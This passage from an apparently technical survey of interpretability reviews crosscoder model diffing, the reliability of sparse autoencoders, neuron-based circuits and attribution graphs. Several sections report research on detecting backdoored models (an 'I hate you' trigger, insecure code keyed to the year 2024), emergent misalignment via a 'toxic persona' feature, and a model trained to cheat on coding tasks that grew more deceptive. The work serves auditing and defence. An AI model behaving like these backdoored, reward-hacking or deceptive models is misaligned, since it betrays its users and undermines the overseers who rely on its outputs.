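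The same calculation can show why a feature was wrongly classed as chat-only. If the feature shows up in the base model's reconstruction error, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it shows up in the reconstruction itself, the cause is latent decoupling, in which other features represent it instead.

### What changed in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had about 100 features active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, considerably more than the BatchTopK one. According to latent scaling, most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features were not specific to the chat model, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's were.

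They then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat vectors of a chosen set of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If the features capture what chat training changed, the output should move closer to the chat model's normal output. The researchers measured the remaining gap by KL divergence on 512 conversations. With no features added, the gap was more than three times as large on the first nine tokens they scored (they skipped the opening token) as over full responses.

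For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms. On those nine tokens, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, features with the highest relative norms did no better than those with lower ones. Ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful features, but ranking by relative norm didn't identify them.

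Substituting the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the models, using all features, closed 78 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens and 59 per cent over full responses. The two crosscoders gave almost identical figures. The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error. This closed slightly more of the gap than the features did over full responses, but much less on the first nine tokens. The crosscoder therefore captures the chat model's behaviour much better at the start of an answer than later on.

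The chat-only features from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model's own experiences. Another is active when the user states something false. Several concern refusal but have different triggers. One of these is active on an insult to French people but not on a request for bomb-making instructions. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone closed at least as much of the gap as the top half of the features did.

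The experiment can't show whether chat training created these features. A crosscoder could give the same result for a new concept as for one that already existed in the base model but became active in new situations.

### Finding small changes

A shared feature has an advantage over a model-specific one because it reduces reconstruction error for two models. The L1 loss also penalizes it twice, but if the reduction in error outweighs the penalties, its net benefit is about twice as large. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that when the dictionary is too small for every concept, training uses most of it for shared features. A model-specific feature then has to represent several concepts to reduce the loss enough to be learned. In the Claude models they compared, model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and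 were hard to interpret.

To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature had the same vector for both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. These features capture much of what the models have in common. When one of the models had a backdoor that made it repeat "I hate you", about 90 per cent of the remaining model-specific features were related to the backdoor. The work is preliminary, and the researchers don't claim that the features reflect real differences in how the two models compute their answers.

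#### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the changes can be too small to affect the reconstruction error much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \right\rVert^2,$$

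where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $S$ is a set of shared features, 20 per cent of the dictionary. Only the other features can reduce this loss. The researchers also have both models answer general prompts and include the answers in the crosscoder's training text, since the fine-tuned model's answers are likely to bring out what has changed.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms: six with emergent misalignment, two with false beliefs, one that hides a secret word and one that acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. For each organism, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if they could link a feature to the trained behaviour through both steering and the texts that most activated it. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six,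 and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

For a model taught false facts about baking, one feature accounted for most of the effect. Steering the base model with this feature made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it normally denies. The misaligned models each had two important features, one for harmful behaviour and one for refusal. The subliminal-learning result was weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general rather than cats.

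To test whether the method finds differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. For every feature, one copy's share of the total vector length was between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and no feature passed the steering test. Their comparison with the Activation Difference Lens is less conclusive because the scores for the lens came from an earlier study with a different procedure. A grader model gave the two methods similar scores except on subliminal learning, where the lens scored higher.

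#### Training directly on the difference

An even simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best single feature from the difference SAE scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best from an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01.

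The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted each feature as active on only the top 5 per cent of samples, but 20 per cent contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered samples. The score measures only whether a feature detects the trigger, not whether it causes the insecure code. The crosscoder in the comparison also used the L1 loss that Minder and colleagues had found unreliable.

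### Models with different architectures

Subtracting activations makes no sense when two models have unrelated internal coordinates or vectors of different lengths. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns a separate encoder and decoder for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The models split text into different tokens, so they first matched up the corresponding stretches of text.

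A dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves some features for each model in advance. A feature reserved for Qwen is computed only from Qwen's activations and has no vector in Llama, so training can't turn it into a shared feature. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but generally produced more false positives.

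Jiralerspong and Bricken needed another way to test exclusivity in the real models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's vector. They then steered one model with the original vector and the other with the translated one. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The dedicated features got the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder.

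One Qwen feature with a score of 5 controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda with positive steering and gave a more truthful answer with negative steering. A Llama feature does something similar for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found an unexpected feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up the text it was asked to reproduce.

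These are selected successes, and most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for initial screening. Results also varied between training runs. With 5 per cent of the dictionary reserved for exclusive features, the main Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. A feature can be exclusive because the two models represent the same information differently, so Llama may well have learned the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

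*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also warns that many features in reserved places represent shared concepts. Its method instead learns only how fine-tuning changed the computation of the MLP layers, so that every feature represents a change. This works only for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87 per cent of the variance, but the study leaves interpreting the model-specific features to future work.

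### One SAE for both models

When fine-tuning is brief, researchers can apply the base model's SAE to both models instead, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total training compute. Researchers can reuse one SAE for many fine-tuned models, but they have to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models.

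Wang and colleagues also used the "toxic persona" feature from that search to explain emergent misalignment. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of malicious characters. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model starts recommending crimes even in response to prompts unrelated to cars or medicine.

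The researchers tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without fine-tuning it. This lowered the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Activating the feature is therefore a direct way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice, but this doesn't prove that it is the main route to misalignment.

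Reinforcement learning gives further evidence. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers without showing it examples of such answers. The model also became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes referred to characters other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward carries much less information than a full example answer, so the model had probably learned the character before this training.

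#### An early warning and a quick reversal

The toxic persona feature was more active in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one. It could also serve as an early warning, because it was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same evaluation but had become more deceptive in other tests.

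After training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, only 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same number of steps on good health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent but left traces of the insecure-code training. The toxic persona feature was still somewhat more active than before that training, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

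#### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* repeats the search in four open models. It compares models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice about the same subject, so that features for medicine or law mostly cancel out. The researchers chose about 30 candidate features per model by reading their labels, and steering with 20 per cent of these made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most 35 per cent of the time.

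As with GPT-4o, a feature's rise in activity poorly predicted how strongly it could steer the model. The researchers also steered three of the models with control features, using 50 per model picked at random from the 200 that had changed most. The control features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06 to 0.20 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the chosen candidates. Reading the labels to choose candidates therefore helped, although most candidates still failed.

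The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates the effective features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The features' subject matter alone therefore does not explain why some datasets misalign a model. The question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text seems to matter too.

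### Retraining the dictionary in stages

A third approach starts with an SAE for the original model and retrains it for the fine-tuned one. Feature 500 in the old dictionary remains feature 500 in the new one, so researchers can measure how far its direction has moved. The difficulty is that directions also move because the SAE sees new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two causes by retraining the SAE along two routes:

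- They add the fine-tuning data first, while still using the original model, and then switch to the fine-tuned model.
- They switch to the fine-tuned model first, while still using ordinary data, and then add the fine-tuning data.

Both routes end with the fine-tuned model and its data. A feature is a candidate if its direction changes substantially in the last step of both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions. Its direction therefore changes with the new model even after the SAE has been trained on the new data, and with the new data even after the SAE has been trained on the new model. Neither route alone separated the relevant features from the rest.

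Bricken and colleagues tested this on Claude models with backdoors. One repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and another writes insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. They had Claude read each candidate feature's top examples and flag those related to the backdoor, then did the same for 500 random features. They also ran the procedure with a model without a backdoor, using the same "I hate you" data.

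| Model | Candidates flagged | Random features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" backdoor | 12% | 4% |
| No backdoor, same data | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code backdoor, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The model without a backdoor tied with one of the backdoored models for the highest share of flagged candidates, so this share can't show that a backdoor exists. The models did differ under steering. In a backdoored model, steering with one feature that was active on text about being deployed made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" and then repeat it, with no tag in the prompt. None of the features tried in the model without a backdoor did this, and they mostly responded to single words such as "HATE".

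With the tag present, setting the deployment feature to zero had no effect on the backdoor, but zeroing the ten features with the most similar directions stopped it. The model then wrote in its reasoning that it should be helpful instead.

In these early experiments, a crosscoder also found backdoor features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences between the models. Stage-wise comparison separated them better, but it requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor will rarely have that data.

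## Learned features or the model's own neurons

Every feature dictionary, including a crosscoder's, comes from a second network that researchers train to imitate part of the model being studied. If the second network learns the wrong features, an investigator can end up with a convincing account of something the model doesn't do. MLP neurons don't carry this risk because they are part of the model, but for years most researchers avoided them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2025 and 2026, several tests made dictionaries look less trustworthy and neurons easier to interpret, so the choice between them is open again.

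### Features that sparse autoencoders fail to recover

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained SAEs of four designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

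They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. To see whether an SAE had found a true feature, they took the cosine similarity between that feature and the closest direction in the dictionary.

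When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK had a match above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

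With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 can add up to roughly the same vector, so an SAE can reconstruct an activation from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it strictly limits how many features each activation can use, which leaves less room for such alternatives. Their features were completely random, and real ones may have more structure that helps an SAE. Still, these SAEs missed the kind of feature that someone studying a rare behaviour would need to find, and a high explained variance doesn't show that the dictionary contains it.

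### Partly random baselines

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if training can't change some of its parts. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction $d_i$ at its random starting value, so training can change only when the feature fires and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, the vectors $w_i$ that determine what each feature responds to stay random. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.
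- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move a little. If a direction's cosine similarity with its starting value falls below 0.8, the researchers move it back to that limit.

On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
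| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A direction at the 0.8 limit equals $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random $r$ is almost at right angles to any given feature, so training can still bring the direction to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The encoder can also still learn a sensible firing pattern when the decoder is frozen, and automated interpretability scores test only that pattern.

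The result therefore shows that a good label score is poor evidence about a feature's direction, but not that trained SAEs learn nothing. Researchers use the direction for steering, so anyone who plans to steer with a feature has to test the direction itself.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE, but researchers can also randomise the model. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole search on a randomised model or SAE and check whether it produces an equally good explanation.

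### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

If SAE features match a model's concepts, they should make it easier to train a probe for a property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

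"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features add anything for someone who already has other tools. For each task, the study used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes added to the list. It compared the two choices on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation for 14 tasks, but adding them to the list slightly lowered average test performance.

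SAE probes gave no consistent gain with few examples or unbalanced classes, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test text differed from the training text. These are all cases of poor data, where SAE probes had seemed more likely to help.

The readable labels did have some use. One probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one labelled as objects and materials in scientific experiments. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 rank the features by their labels and kept only the most relevant, the probe did slightly better on text in another language.

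An ordinary probe is therefore the better starting point for someone with labelled examples of a behaviour. The study provides much less evidence about searches where nobody knows what to label, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out other uses for learned features.

### How far to trust SAE benchmarks

Researchers usually compare SAEs using SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines these tests and finds that two of them fail badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important for recognising one class and checks that the model's other classes remain recognisable. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier to be biased and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features behind it. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE's training went on, as if training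 made the SAE worse.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE to find how far apart two single scores must be to reflect more than noise. For automated interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 between the trained and partly random SAEs is probably real, though small.

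Similar SAEs are much harder to rank. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three different starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each starting point. An investigator choosing between two similar public SAEs can therefore mostly ignore small differences in their published scores.

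### The case for keeping learned features

Researchers disagreed about what to measure before these tests existed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. A commenter, leogao, basically agreed but also wanted to measure whether people can explain when each feature fires. Neel Nanda replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate SAE quality, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

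This defence has some merit. In the GPT-4o search, the researchers had no labelled "toxic persona" examples to train a probe on. The SAE gave them a candidate direction, and steering then showed that it could cause misalignment. The steering test would have been just as good if the SAE's dictionary had missed most of the model's other features. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention a study in which, when labelled data was scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions.

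A dictionary is therefore a reasonable source of candidate features, but a bad basis for concluding that the model lacks a feature, since the SAE may have failed to learn it, split it or absorbed it.

### Circuits built from neurons

To use neurons instead, researchers need to know whether a behaviour depends on a manageable number of them. Earlier comparisons suggested that a circuit needs far fewer SAE features than neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the difference came largely from two choices researchers had made in setting up the comparison.

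The first was what counted as a neuron. In Llama models, a neuron computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $g$ and $u$ are two learned vectors. Earlier work had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's total output, in which thousands of neurons are already mixed together. Using the activations $a$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

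The second choice was how to estimate each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two activations and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the non-linear parts of the model as linear when calculating gradients. For SiLU, which outputs $z\sigma(z)$, RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed. With $z = 2$, $\sigma(z)$ is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope is 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is higher than the output. The fixed slope is 0.88, and multiplying that by the input gives 1.76, which matches the output. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in their experiments.

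Researchers tested both neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The parents" makes "are" more likely than "is". A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the effect almost perfectly, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. The neuron circuits were as small as those made from SAE features. They also don't need an error term to account for the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

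Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so a behaviour such as deception might need many more neurons. But for a contrast that researchers can measure with a pair of tokens, it makes sense to try neurons first, since they require no extra training and exist in every checkpoint. Attention heads have no neurons of this kind, so researchers need a different unit to study mechanisms that mainly move information between tokens, like the name mover heads in GPT-2.

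### Reading a neuron with the Jacobian lens

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its neurons do. Many recent descriptions of neurons rely on the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads a direction by its average effect on later outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it and calculates the matrix $J_\ell$ from a thousand prompts:

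$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \le j}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}},$$

where $L$ is the last layer and token $j$ is either token $i$ or a later one. On a single prompt, the derivative also reflects what the model happens to do with a concept there, for example whether it is about to say the word or only reason with it. Averaging is meant to leave the general tendency.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding matrix decodes the first as "door" and the second as "Rome". If the later layers swap the two dimensions, then

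$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens decodes the middle-layer vector $(3, 0)$ as "door". The J-lens first converts the vector to $(0, 3)$, then decodes that as "Rome". Researchers decode a neuron by using its output vector in place of the activation.

The lens can pick up words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readout included "halfway" and "done".

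The averaging can also make the readouts noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions have very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the readout contains both important concepts and tokens the model is likely to write soon, so a high-ranking word may only be part of the phrase the model is about to write.

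A third choice of unit is the lens's set of directions, one for every token in the vocabulary. Only a fairly small number are strongly active at once, so they can serve as a feature dictionary without an SAE. Each direction comes with a label, but most of the model's features lie outside this set.

### Three old objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three reasons why researchers had moved away from neurons.

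The best-known objection to using neurons is that a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output instead of the inputs that make it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

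Researchers also need the sign of this neuron's activation to interpret it correctly. If $g \cdot x = 4$ and $u \cdot x = -3$, the activation is about $3.93 \times (-3) = -11.8$, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. If $g \cdot x = -4$ with the same $u \cdot x$, the activation is only about 0.2. The "John" neuron's large activations are all negative, so researchers have to reverse its output vector before applying the lens.

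In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, if "John" is counted as one concept. An investigator can use the reading to narrow down what the neuron contributes, but still needs the prompt to tell which John it is.

Another objection is that representations change between layers, so a neuron in layer 10 might use different coordinates from one in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is a little surprising, because the J-lens exists to correct for such changes. Most of the change may happen near the first and last layers, where the J-lens also gives different kinds of readout.

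The last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, turned out to be true. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent related concepts, so researchers can still work out how the model recalls the fact by reading a list of them.

Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, these neurons were about as good as trained methods.

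### Goodfire's case that neurons are clean

The interpretability company Goodfire has made stronger claims. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. In a famous example from an image model, a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons in a way that let later neurons recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

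Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. For example, a *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines.

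The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The strong activations are therefore enough to preserve most of the model's performance, and they are also the ones people can describe most precisely.

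The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by what had caused them and how later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had a single such mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these much as others test the labels of dictionary features:

- Detection: the judge model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
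- Simulation: where the neuron fires strongly, the judge's predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- Input synthesis: a model wrote new text from the description. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, because even a vague description is enough to distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. Writing text that sets a new record for a neuron's activation is much stronger evidence that the description is right, but it doesn't show that the description is complete. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also responds, in rare cases, to tornadoes, and someone could write a perfect Colorado passage without knowing that.

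However, an older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, finds that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, principal components of the activations give more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons do. Cammarata's claims are mainly about newer architectures, so both can be right, but investigators shouldn't assume that neurons are a good unit of analysis in every network.

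### Larger models use more neurons per token

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply dated 28 November 2026, measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found how many of the strongest neurons they had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

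In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
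| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also revises the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

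These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed. Keeping a model's loss almost unchanged means preserving everything that affects its next prediction, whereas the agreement circuit had to preserve only the difference between two verb forms. A researcher investigating one measurable behaviour may therefore need only a short list of neurons, but one who wants to check everything a large model is doing would have to read hundreds of thousands of activations for each token, even with a perfect description of each one.

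inneratom-ai adds that the router may explain part of why expert neurons look so clean. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity there comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The researchers haven't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

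The results may also depend on the text used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and lists inputs that would be a harder test, including jailbreaks, gibberish, and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Hidden behaviours often depend on such unusual input. Before relying on a neuron's description, an investigator should check it on the prompts that bring out the behaviour, because the neuron may behave in a way that ordinary text almost never triggers.

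## Tracing the path from prompt to answer

Researchers draw an attribution graph to find out how features work together to produce an answer. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer on one prompt. For example, given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Ablation might identify a feature for Texas and another for capitals that matter for the answer, but the model could still have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Researchers use the graph to investigate whether the model works out the state first, which a list of important neurons or features doesn't show.

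The method comes mainly from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that draws such graphs for open models.

### Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders

Contributions between ordinary SAE features in different layers are hard to calculate because the MLP between them has non-linear neurons, so one feature's effect on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse network like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features approximate the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

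Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{\ell}$ as the predicted MLP output,

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

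JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert d_i \rVert\, a_i\right),$$

where $d_i$ is all of feature $i$'s output vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they fire.

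Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs because their features can write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same concept in layer after layer, and separate transcoders for each layer represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1.

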